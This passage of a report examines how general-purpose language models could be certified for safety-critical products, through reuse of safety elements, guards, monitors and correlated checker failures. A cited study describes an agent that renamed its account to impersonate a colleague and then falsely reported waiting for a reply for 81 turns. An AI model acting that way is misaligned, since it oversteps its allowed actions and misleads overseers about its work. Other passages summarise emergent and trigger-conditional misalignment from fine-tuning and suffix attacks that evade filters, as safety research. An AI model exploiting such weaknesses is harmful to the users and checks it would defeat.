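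A third method extrapolates from a small test to a whole deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even when that probability is tiny, and uses the results to forecast the highest probability among the far more numerous queries in real use. The method therefore accounts for queries that are too rare to appear in a test of 1,000 but may appear daily among millions.

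All three methods produce estimates rather than guaranteed limits. The first two need a signal that rises as a failure approaches. An agent that almost types the wrong address gives such a signal, but one that confidently misunderstands a contract may give none. The forecasting method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, so it has the same operational profile problem. Researchers can check an estimate only against events common enough to measure another way. For rarer events, they have to extrapolate, as Butler and Finelli's successors would have to do for the 23rd fault.

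### What the guarantees cover

Some methods do come with a mathematical guarantee. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that lets a system withhold answers it is unsure of. A company collects n past questions with checked answers, records how confident the model was in its errors, and sets a confidence threshold. If the next question comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The company can therefore limit the probability of giving a wrong answer, but the lowest limit it can achieve without withholding everything is

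1/(n + 1)

A limit of one in 1,000 takes 999 checked questions, and a limit of one in a million takes 999,999. The technique gives a firmer conclusion than a benchmark score but still needs large samples. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses it to remove the less certain claims from an answer, and achieves guarantees of 80% to 90% correctness while keeping most of the original text. The guarantee is an average over all questions from the same source, so it can hold even if the model does much worse on some topics, such as rare diseases.

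Other guarantees concern attacks. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence against attackers who add up to 20 meaningless word fragments to the end of a harmful request to get it past a filter. The defence deletes fragments from the end one at a time and shows every shortened version to the filter. One of these versions must be the original request, so if the filter would have caught the original, the defence is certain to catch the disguised one. This is proven for every possible ending of up to 20 fragments. The guarantee does not cover reworded requests, longer additions, or harmful requests that the filter would have missed anyway.

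The most ambitious proposals, known as "Guaranteed Safe AI", aim to prove that a system's actions are safe in a model of the world. Bloomfield and Rushby regard them as speculative. Littlewood and Strigini had already identified two limits of any proof about software. First, the proof may contain a mistake, though they expected better techniques to make this less likely. This is becoming a smaller concern now that AI systems write computer-checked proofs of famous theorems. Second, a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

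Engineers can prove that an accounting program never pays more than €500 at a time, because the amount is a number inside the program. To prove that the office agent never pays an invoice before it is due, they would first have to define "due" for every contract the company has signed. If an employee then recorded a delivery that never arrived, the agent would pay the invoice wrongly even though the proof was valid.

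## Can a model be certified once and reused in many products?

Few integrators would have the resources to judge three million conversations before putting a model into a product. The developer could do this once and supply the evidence with the model, provided the evidence were also valid for products the developer had never seen. Makers of microchips, controllers and software libraries already do this, under rules that divide the work between maker and integrator.

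### Four routes to reuse

| Route | What the maker states | What the integrator must check | What voids the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety element out of context (cars, ISO 26262) | The hazards, safety level and surroundings it assumed, and what the part does if they apply | That every assumption holds in this car | A false assumption |
| Compliant item (IEC 61508) | Functions, failure modes, systematic capability, version and restrictions, in a safety manual | That the part suits this safety function in this configuration | Another version, or a configuration outside the manual |
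| Software of unknown provenance (medical devices, IEC 62304) | Often only a product description and a list of known bugs | Its own requirements, the exact version, and whether known bugs could cause harm | The maker claims nothing about safety; a new version reopens the integrator's analysis |
| Proven in use | A record of earlier service | That the new use matches the old one | A change in the hardware or the mix of inputs |

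Suppliers of car parts often don't know which cars their parts will go into. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), an article from a certification company, explains how suppliers work without this information. The supplier assumes plausible hazards and an ASIL (the automotive version of a SIL), derives requirements from them, tests the part against those requirements and records the assumptions in a safety manual. An assumption of use is a condition that the supplier relies on and the carmaker must satisfy, such as a separate circuit restarting the chip if it hangs. The ASIL stays provisional until the carmaker has integrated the part. Intertek finds that most integration problems come from violated assumptions rather than technical failures.

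*Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* (Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues) expresses such assumptions as contracts. Its example is a program that moves a lifting arm to a preset position on two different construction machines. A "strong" contract must hold on every machine, while a "weak" one holds only in some settings, since the program's accuracy may depend on the machine's physical properties.

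Under IEC 61508, the safety manual matters more than the certificate. According to The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), the standard requires a manual for every compliant part but doesn't require a certificate. The maker knows how the part can fail but not how a plant will use it, so the maker can't tell which failures are dangerous. For example, a valve that sticks shut is harmless on the inlet of a tank of gas and liquid but could cause an explosion on the outlet.

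IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has a category for software of unknown provenance. It covers ready-made software not written for medical devices, and older software without adequate development records. A general-purpose model easily fits this category. The device maker must write down what it needs from the software, record the version and review the supplier's published bugs. The bug review is difficult for a model because its developer can say little more than that it sometimes invents facts, while the supplier of an operating system can describe a fault and the conditions that trigger it.

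A popular chatbot gathers more operating experience in a week than most valves do in their lifetimes, so a proven-in-use argument looks more promising, but IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a specification on reused software, allows it only for SIL 1 and 2. The integrator must document every combination of inputs, sequence and timing that will occur in the new use, and show that each occurred in the old use with the same relative frequency. The hardware and the pattern of demands must also be identical. In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a 2013 mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one participant reports a general view that companies are unlikely to have good enough data even for SIL 2.

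The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows why the conditions are strict. Its guidance software had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket flew a faster path, and a speed value became too large for the space programmers had reserved for it. The rocket broke up within a minute of launch. A participant in the same discussion says the old and new ranges of inputs did not overlap. A general-purpose model's old and new inputs usually overlap, but in different proportions. The law firm, for example, sends far more contracts than the developer's testers did. The service record is also incomplete, because users can't report wrong summaries they don't notice.

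ISO's newer guidance for cars, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), calls for an assurance argument for each project and leaves the hazard analysis at vehicle level. It explains that applications vary too much for it to list detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptable.

### A draft safety manual for a model

The 61508 Association offers a checklist of 22 items for a safety manual. The most relevant items might look like this for a general-purpose model used in products such as the office agent. The model and its figures are invented.

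| Entry | What the developer could write | What the integrator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Version 4.1, with a checksum for the weights and a list of settings | Confirm the version and block automatic upgrades |
| Function | Produces text and tool calls from text and images; performs no safety function | Specify the product's functions and pass marks |
| Assumption: permissions | Software outside the model enforces all permissions | Try to exceed them with planted messages |
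| Assumption: irreversible actions | A person or a conventional program checks each one first | List these actions and test the check |
| Assumption: training | Nobody fine-tunes the model | Treat a fine-tuned copy as a new item |
| Known failure modes | Invents facts and sources; obeys instructions hidden in documents; answers reworded requests differently | Decide which of these are dangerous in the product |
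| Failure rate | 4 errors in 1,000 English summaries of up to 20 pages; unknown for other tasks | Measure it on the product's own tasks |
| Safe state | None inside the model | Make the product stop all tool calls and keep the data unchanged |
| Systematic capability | None claimed | Give the model no credit for risk reduction |
| Limits of the evidence | No tests of tasks longer than a day or of several agents together | Test these or exclude them |

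An integrator would learn a good deal from this about what to build, but would also see that the model cannot carry a safety function. The main reason is that the entry on function is too broad for an assessor to check. The missing failure rates matter less, since a manual for software concentrates on matters such as specification, interfaces and compatibility, according to The 61508 Association.

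The product's safety also depends mostly on the assumptions rather than on the model. If the product catches every dangerous error, it would be just as safe with a much worse model. A chip maker relies on assumptions too, but it still guarantees something about the chip, and the carmaker can check many of the assumptions with instruments. The integrator of a model can test whether software enforces permissions, but it can't measure whether a tired employee reads each email before approving it.

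A developer could do better for particular uses by borrowing weak contracts from Šljivo and colleagues. For example, the developer might guarantee that the model, when given one fixed prompt and typed English emails, confuses complaints with invoices less than once in 100 emails. Many companies could reuse that guarantee, but like a published list of supported functions, it would not help buyers who want the model for something else.

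Even the last row of the manual is hard to fill in, because the developer must know what its own tests don't cover. Yu and colleagues reviewed safety benchmarks and found that only 34% specify the risks they leave out.

### What developers hand over now

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card with each major model. A card typically reports tests for dangerous capabilities, refusal of harmful requests, resistance to planted instructions and, more recently, deception. It often covers failure modes in more detail than an ordinary component manual. But developers mainly use the card to explain why they considered the model fit for release. They rarely specify what conditions an integrator's product must meet because of a weakness in the model, or which test results stop applying when someone adds a tool.

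The EU AI Act adds a legal duty. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. An annex sets the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into;
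- the acceptable use policy and the licence;
- the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the software, tools and instructions that integration requires;
- the type and origin of the training data.

This covers the identity and interface entries of the draft manual fairly well. The annex doesn't require failure modes, test results or assumptions of use, although the general duty to explain limitations could cover some of them. An acceptable use policy resembles a list of assumptions, but it's a legal document. A clause such as "Do not use for medical diagnosis" establishes who is to blame if a customer does so, but doesn't specify what an engineer should build to prevent it. The duty also exempts free and open-source models unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

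*Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) concludes that organisations buying AI tools often lack the information they need for a meaningful risk assessment, partly because suppliers keep their systems secret. It draws on a review of 333 sources for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) describes the same difficulty for engineers who integrate closed models into safety-critical products. AIST's advice to choose a model whose maker discloses enough information is sensible, but it only helps if such a model exists.

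### When narrow training changes the whole model

A safety manual describes one version of a model. Companies often adapt that version by fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on a small set of their own examples. This may also change the model's behavior on subjects those examples don't cover.

In 2025 a team led by Jan Betley found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior elsewhere. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. A copy trained on secure code did not behave this way. The team called the effect emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the well-known misalignment rate of 20% came from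 eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and showed that it also occurs outside code. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either the correct or the incorrect answers and tested them on 44 prompts. Training on incorrect answers in any field produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

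Wang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model and found a pattern of activity that they associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned copies behave better. This suggests that the fine-tuning brought out a character the model could already play, which would explain why the misbehavior extended so far beyond the subject of the training examples.

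Later work confirms the effect in some models and finds it weak or absent in others. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), copies fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models with different initial training, and all four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including some that had behaved much better beforehand. But when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, only two, the very large DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both of their runs. Three others did in one of two.

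Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models learned the coding task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early prevented the misalignment in five of seven cases while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. A company that fine-tunes a model can do the same, as long as it tests general behaviour during training and not just the task.

Repairing a model afterwards is less dependable. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw a similar recovery after only 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

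The most awkward result for an assessor is that a model can give almost no misaligned answers to standard questions but many more when the prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they added an instruction to format each answer as Python code, which resembled the training data, the rate rose to 25.0%. For GPT-4.1 it rose from at most 2.1% to 43.3%. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to "I feel bored on a road trip", but when the trip was a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

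An assessor who used only the standard questions would have passed these models. Finding the fault would require the assessor to know what was in the training data and write prompts that resemble it. Even inspecting the data may not be enough. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model can become misaligned when trained on number sequences that a misaligned model produced, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

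Most companies don't train models on insecure code or poisonous recipes. When the training data was written naturally by people, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. So a typical fine-tuned model is probably not broadly misaligned. But a certificate would survive fine-tuning only if a change in one subject left the others unchanged, and the experiments show that this can't be assumed.

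### What counts as the same item

The 61508 Association advises buyers to check that a certificate matches the software version they will receive. A company that rents a model may not be able to check this, because the provider can change the weights, the filters or the hidden instructions without notice.

Such changes can greatly affect how a model behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The following month xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up violence against white South Africans in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, which can be changed without retraining the model.

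The certified item could be the weights alone. The certificate would then remain valid after any change of prompt, but a single figure for the weights would mean little, because the same weights can behave very differently under different prompts, as Dubiński and colleagues found. At the other extreme, the item could be the exact combination of weights, prompt, settings, tools and filters, much as AIST treats the model, prompt and output filter as a set. Evidence about that combination is far more informative, but it applies to only one product, so hardly anyone else could reuse it.

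One possible compromise comes from configurable controllers, whose safety manuals list the permitted combinations of modules and the level each can achieve. Similarly, a model's developer could publish a prompt template in which the customer may change only the company name, the opening hours and the language, and an assessor could test a sample of the permitted variants. A customer who stayed within the template would keep the certificate. This seems workable for an email sorter, but the office agent's instructions and files change every day, so it would fall outside almost any template within a week.

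A new version of the weights always needs new tests. Many companies could manage the 50 hours of reading per release needed to support a claimed limit of one failure in 1,000, but few could manage the 50,000 hours needed for one in a million.

The company has to compare the old and new versions request by request, because versions with the same average score can fail on different requests. Suppose each version fails 10 out of a fixed set of 1,000 requests, so both score 99%. The new version may have fixed all the old errors and introduced 10 others, including a payment to the wrong supplier. Even after comparing every result, the company learns nothing about requests outside the set.

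### Can a model be safe or unsafe by itself?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, would object to certifying a model once for use in many products. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that safety is a property of systems and emerges from how their parts interact. An engineer can say how reliable a valve is, but a claim about the valve's safety is meaningless without a description of the plant around it.

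One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, sensors in the legs produced a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, and the software registered this as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still high above the surface. The sensors were known to produce such signals, and the software met its requirements. Separate certificates for the sensors and the software could both have been accurate.

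Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil. They focus mainly on deliberate misuse. A phishing email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline, and the harmful part is the linked page, which the model never sees. So a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that the main defences must be outside the model, for instance in software that scans incoming mail.

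They allow a few exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce it. They also say their argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and planted instructions than to misuse.

A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* accepts many of these points but rejects the blanket rule. Some measures make sense at the model level and others at the system level, and deciding between them takes judgement. Dangerous knowledge is probably the best example in the reply's favour. If a model has learned how to culture a dangerous pathogen, that knowledge is in its weights whether the product is the office agent, a homework tutor or a fortune-telling chatbot. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) classes such concerns as "upstream" because they arise before anyone has chosen an application.

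Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this example and answered that the information was already on the internet, and that the hard part of making a biological weapon was obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work. But they accepted that AI could help with that work, and their answer becomes weaker as models get better at helping. It would be wasteful for a thousand integrators each to hire biologists to test the same weights.

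A developer can usefully test a model for dangerous knowledge once and tell every customer the result. A positive result carries over between products. If the model explains a dangerous procedure in response to one prompt, an integrator should assume that some other prompt will elicit it too. A negative result carries over less well, because a customer may supply the missing knowledge by connecting the model to a search engine or fine-tuning it on biology papers. Refusals carry over even less well, because they depend on training and instructions that a customer may be able to change.

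Whether a model's information can harm anyone still depends on the product. An email sorter built on the same weights contains all the model's information about pathogens, but it can only give users the labels "invoice", "complaint" and "other".

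## Can the surrounding system carry the safety claim instead of the model?

Nobody has to trust the model inside the email sorter, because ordinary code discards all of the model's output except three labels. Safety engineers have long taken the same approach to parts they can't vouch for. Instead of claiming that the part is safe, they base the safety claim on something simpler that checks what the part does and can force the system into a safe state. A safe state is one in which the hazard can't cause harm, such as a stopped train or a closed valve. AIST's advice to build quality outside the model follows similar reasoning.

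### No credit for the model

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a range of approaches. Some developers train, test and restrict an AI component until they are willing to rely on it. Others base the safety argument entirely on conventionally engineered guards. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer guards, because they see no feasible way to understand a learned model well enough to claim that it rarely fails. Engineers used much the same methods years ago to put off-the-shelf software into critical products.

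Carmakers have a formal version called decomposition. ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a requirement at ASIL D, the strictest automotive level, between two independent elements in three ways:

| One element | The other element |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | No safety level, only ordinary quality management |
| ASIL C | ASIL A |
| ASIL B | ASIL B |

If a manufacturer can't claim any level for a learned driving system, only the top row is available, and the checker has to meet ASIL D in full. Decomposition therefore moves the work of reaching ASIL D to a part simple enough for engineers to do it, but doesn't reduce that work. They must also show that no single fault, such as the loss of a shared power supply, can make both the driving system and the checker fail.

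*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives an example from Blocksworld, a toy problem in which a robot stacks blocks. GPT-4 proposes a plan, and a conventional program approves it only if every move follows the rules and the plan reaches the goal. The robot therefore executes only valid plans, no matter how often GPT-4 is wrong. Other checkers work during execution, such as a filter that changes a dangerous action into a safe one and a monitor that hands control to a fallback when the system approaches a limit.

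A monitor has to act early enough for the fallback to work. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. Suppose it flies at 20 metres per second, the guard takes a second to react, and the aircraft can then lose 4 metres per second of speed every second. It needs

20 × 1 + 20²/(2 × 4) = 70 metres

to stop, so the guard must take over at least 70 metres before the boundary. The guard needs only position and speed, which conventional instruments supply, and it does the same job whatever AI is flying the aircraft.

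Self-driving cars are harder to guard. If the guard gets the positions of pedestrians from the same learned vision system as the driving software, both will miss any pedestrian the vision system overlooks, even if the guard calculates braking distances perfectly. A guard with its own radar avoids this problem but can interpret much less of the scene. In tests by the American Automobile Association, which Bloomfield and Rushby cite, automatic emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

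### Layers of protection and the hierarchy of controls

Nuclear power stations usually have several layers. The control system runs the plant efficiently. If conditions drift, a limitation system brings them back within safe bounds while the plant keeps running. If that fails, a shutdown system stops the reactor. Only the shutdown system carries the safety claim, but the limitation system is still worth having because emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive.

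Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar arrangement for cars. Suppose the driving software detects a cardboard box ahead and prepares to drive over it. A simple emergency guard would detect only an unknown obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A second learned system focused on safety could change lanes earlier, so the emergency guard would rarely have to act. Engineers must design these layers together, because the driving software has to avoid manoeuvres that are safe but would trigger the guard.

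In a chemical plant, analysts count a layer of protection in their risk calculation only if it can prevent the accident on its own, engineers can test it, and it is independent of the other layers and of whatever started the accident. Much of what AI companies call a guardrail would not qualify. An instruction in the prompt, for example, depends on the model it is supposed to restrain. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) finds that the industry's usual combination of filters and self-checks rarely guarantees safety, because the evidence for it comes mainly from trials and does not prove which cases it covers.

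In the University of York's *AI Guardrails* (2024), a white paper, safety specialists question whether the idea of guardrails is too simple and look to safety engineering for more specific ways to control the risks of general-purpose AI. One long-established tool is the hierarchy of controls from workplace safety, which ranks measures from most to least dependable. The right-hand column applies it to the danger that the office agent pays a fraudulent invoice:

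| Control | In a workshop | For the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Stop using a toxic solvent | Don't let the agent make payments |
| Substitute something less dangerous | Use a milder solvent | Let it pay only from an account with a small balance |
| Engineering control | Enclose the machine | Make the accounting software reject unapproved suppliers |
| Administrative control | Train the workers and put up signs | Ask employees to review payments, and tell the model to watch for fraud |
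| Protective equipment | Issue gloves and masks | Buy insurance and arrange a way to recall payments |

The measures near the top depend least on a person or a model behaving well every time. A company may call both a rule in the accounting software and a sentence in the prompt a "guardrail", but the rule is far more dependable. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that filtering an agent's actions as it works usually can't make up for giving it too many permissions, partly because some harm can't be undone.

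### One in 10,000 or one in 1,000

Suppose a model makes a harmful error in 1% of its tasks, and a checker misses 1% of harmful errors. If they fail independently, a harmful error gets through in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of the tasks, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose that 10% of the failures on each side have a shared cause, such as an out-of-date price list that both the model and the checker consult. Whenever this cause is present, both fail. The other 90% of failures are still independent, so the joint rate is

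0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

The joint failure rate is about one in 1,000 tasks. If the agent carries out 1,000 tasks a week, a harmful error gets through about once a week, compared with once every ten weeks if the failures were independent. A better checker would hardly help, because even if it caught every error that didn't have a shared cause, the joint rate would still be one in 1,000.

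Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, extends this to any number of layers. Let γ be the probability that a shared cause is present, and let ε₁, ε₂ and so on be the probabilities that each layer fails without one. The probability that every layer fails is then at most

γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × …

Extra layers reduce the product but leave γ unchanged. To certify a limit of one in 10,000 from these assumptions, engineers would first have to show that shared causes arise in at most one task in 10,000.

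Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply the failure rates of two diverse systems. Some situations are hard for every component, and testers who look for more of them keep finding more. In San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian, who ended up beneath a self-driving Cruise taxi. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included this situation.

Engineers can sometimes avoid assuming that the model and the guard fail independently by making the guard so simple that it probably contains no faults. Suppose they are 99% confident that it has none, and the model errs on 1% of tasks. Whether the guard contains a fault doesn't depend on which task comes next, so the probability that the model errs and a faulty guard lets the error through is at most 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. The 99% is a judgement that engineers can defend for a payment limit written in a few lines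 of code, but not for a language model.

They can also test the checker on the model's own harmful errors. The joint failure rate equals the model's error rate multiplied by the share of those errors that the checker misses, whether or not the two fail independently. But the errors are hard to collect. By the 3/p rule, showing that the checker misses fewer than 1% takes about 300 harmful errors, and the checker must catch them all. If the model makes one harmful error in every 100 tasks, people have to judge about 30,000 tasks to find that many, without using the checker to help. They would have to repeat this for every new version of the model.

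### When the checker is another language model

Companies often use a second language model to check the first, because it can read anything the first one writes. But developers train their models on much of the same text, and the checker often reads the same documents as the model it checks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as graders tended to overrate models weaker than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

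Some of this agreement arises because some questions have wrong answers that all models tend to give. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this with 38 models and ten benchmarks. On their scale, 0 means two models share wrong answers no more often than chance predicts, and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how similar the models' writing was by compressing their outputs together. Pairs with the most similar writing averaged 0.17 on the shared-error scale, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.09. Choosing dissimilar models therefore seems to reduce the excess by about half. A company still can't ignore the wrong answers that models tend to have in common, because its checker may make the same mistakes.

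Using the same model as both worker and checker is worse than using two different models. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model's. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the problems models found when reviewing the same work. Separate sessions of one model shared 52–62% of their findings, while different models shared 37–46%. Some of that difference may only reflect how many problems each model found.

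Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, followed up the experiment in which people wrote 27 versions of a program, this time using AI programmers. They gave the original specification to agents from several companies, then ran a million inputs through each of the 48 programs that passed a screening test. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometric mistake. They drew the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

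Redundancy still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million when three programs voted. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* that voting among three or five programs gave 43–44% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. The figure was below 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

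### A gas tank and an office

Suppose a plant's owner lets a general-purpose model operate the tank that separates gas from liquid. The model opens and closes the ordinary valves. The pressure trip keeps its own sensor, controller and inlet valve, and the model cannot change the trip's settings. This arrangement can work well because pressure is measurable, closing the inlet is safe, and the trip works regardless of why the pressure is rising.

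The model's quality still matters, because it determines how often the trip must act. In the original calculation, the pressure ran away once a year and the trip was allowed to fail on one demand in 100. If the pressure runs away only once in 10 years under the model's control, the trip can be allowed to fail on one demand in 10, which calls for a lower SIL. The engineers also have to repeat the hazard analysis, because the trip protects only against high pressure, and the model may create other hazards by combining valve movements in ways no conventional controller would.

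The office agent has some hazards of this kind. The €500 payment limit works like the pressure trip, since refusing a payment stops the money from leaving. But suppose the agent emails a supplier that a contract has a notice period of three months when it is six. The email goes to the right address in the usual format. Only someone who has read and understood the contract could find the error.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a rule-based monitor on 374 of an agent's tool calls, each altered to be wrong but still well formed. The monitor raised an alarm in 3.2% of the altered runs and in 3.5% of the same tasks without the alteration, so it did not detect the errors.

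Simple checks do much better when there is something definite to check. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) used ordinary code to recompute an agent's totals and to confirm that its tools had returned results of the right form. These checks caught 60% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. A monitor that looked for unusual behaviour caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. When the checks also confirmed that the agent had made every tool call the task required, they caught 96%. That extra check needs a list of the required calls, which a company can't write in advance for a request such as "sort out the Hendriks complaint".

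The remaining option is a checker that judges meaning, but such a checker has to understand the work about as well as the agent does. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a stronger language model supervised an agent and could veto its final answers. In an early version, 46 of its 118 vetoes rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones, because the supervisor was judging facts it could not verify. The researchers then based the vetoes mainly on checks in ordinary code.

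Even a perfect checker would need a safe state to force the agent into, and stopping the agent isn't always safe. If the agent stops while merging two folders, colleagues may find half the contracts missing. Withholding a payment can lead to a penalty, and withholding a warning about a faulty product could result in a customer being injured.

Undoing the agent's work is often impossible too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent that worked in a simulated software company and had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have changed the account's name back.

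They then used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs of agent systems. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents go wrong, but it suggests many failures are detectable. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it.

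### FAME and other recent proposals

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) propose FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), a monitor for learned components. Engineers write a safety rule in a formal language that can express times and quantities, and software turns the rule into a small monitoring program. If the AI breaks the rule, the system can stop safely, switch to a backup, or continue with reduced performance, such as a lower speed.

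In a driving simulator test, FAME monitored a pedestrian detector. The detector had to recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, with a confidence above 0.8, in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms, which at 95% confidence means the true false-alarm rate is at most 3.6%. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times without giving any warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of them, low sun blinded the camera and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor flagged that a pedestrian it had been tracking had disappeared.

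The monitor uses less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time and clearly adds information, but the results are much too weak to support a high integrity level. Two misses in 31 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 1% to 21%. The researchers also counted failures using the same rule that the monitor enforced, which favours the monitor. They measured only whether it detected a failure, not whether the car then avoided the pedestrian.

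In both failures the monitor missed, the detector had labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence, and no rule covered this. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can apply that rule because it has the true label of each object, but a car on the road would need another way to recognise pedestrians.

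Yang and Wang also suggest that FAME could support certification at ASIL D by pairing the AI with a monitor at a lower level, such as ASIL B. Under the decomposition rules, an ASIL B monitor is enough only if the AI also reaches ASIL B, and their experiment provides no evidence of that. If the AI has no ASIL rating, the monitor must reach ASIL D.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) addresses the lack of a safe state. Its guardrail predicts where an agent's actions are leading and replaces risky actions with safer ones, so the agent can continue. This would suit an office agent better than an emergency stop. However, the guardrail is another learned component, trained by reinforcement learning. It makes its predictions from the AI model's own internal representation of the world, so errors in that representation may also affect the guardrail.

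Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed agents for power grids, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. They found little use of formal verification and runtime monitoring in all four fields, and they recommend developing graded certification like that used in aviation and carmaking. Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, advises companies with riskier uses of generative AI to surround the tool with a wider system that compensates for its failures. He warns that this may be more like developing custom software than using a vendor's program, and that a use that worked in a prototype may not be viable.

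## Can a safety case replace a quality level?

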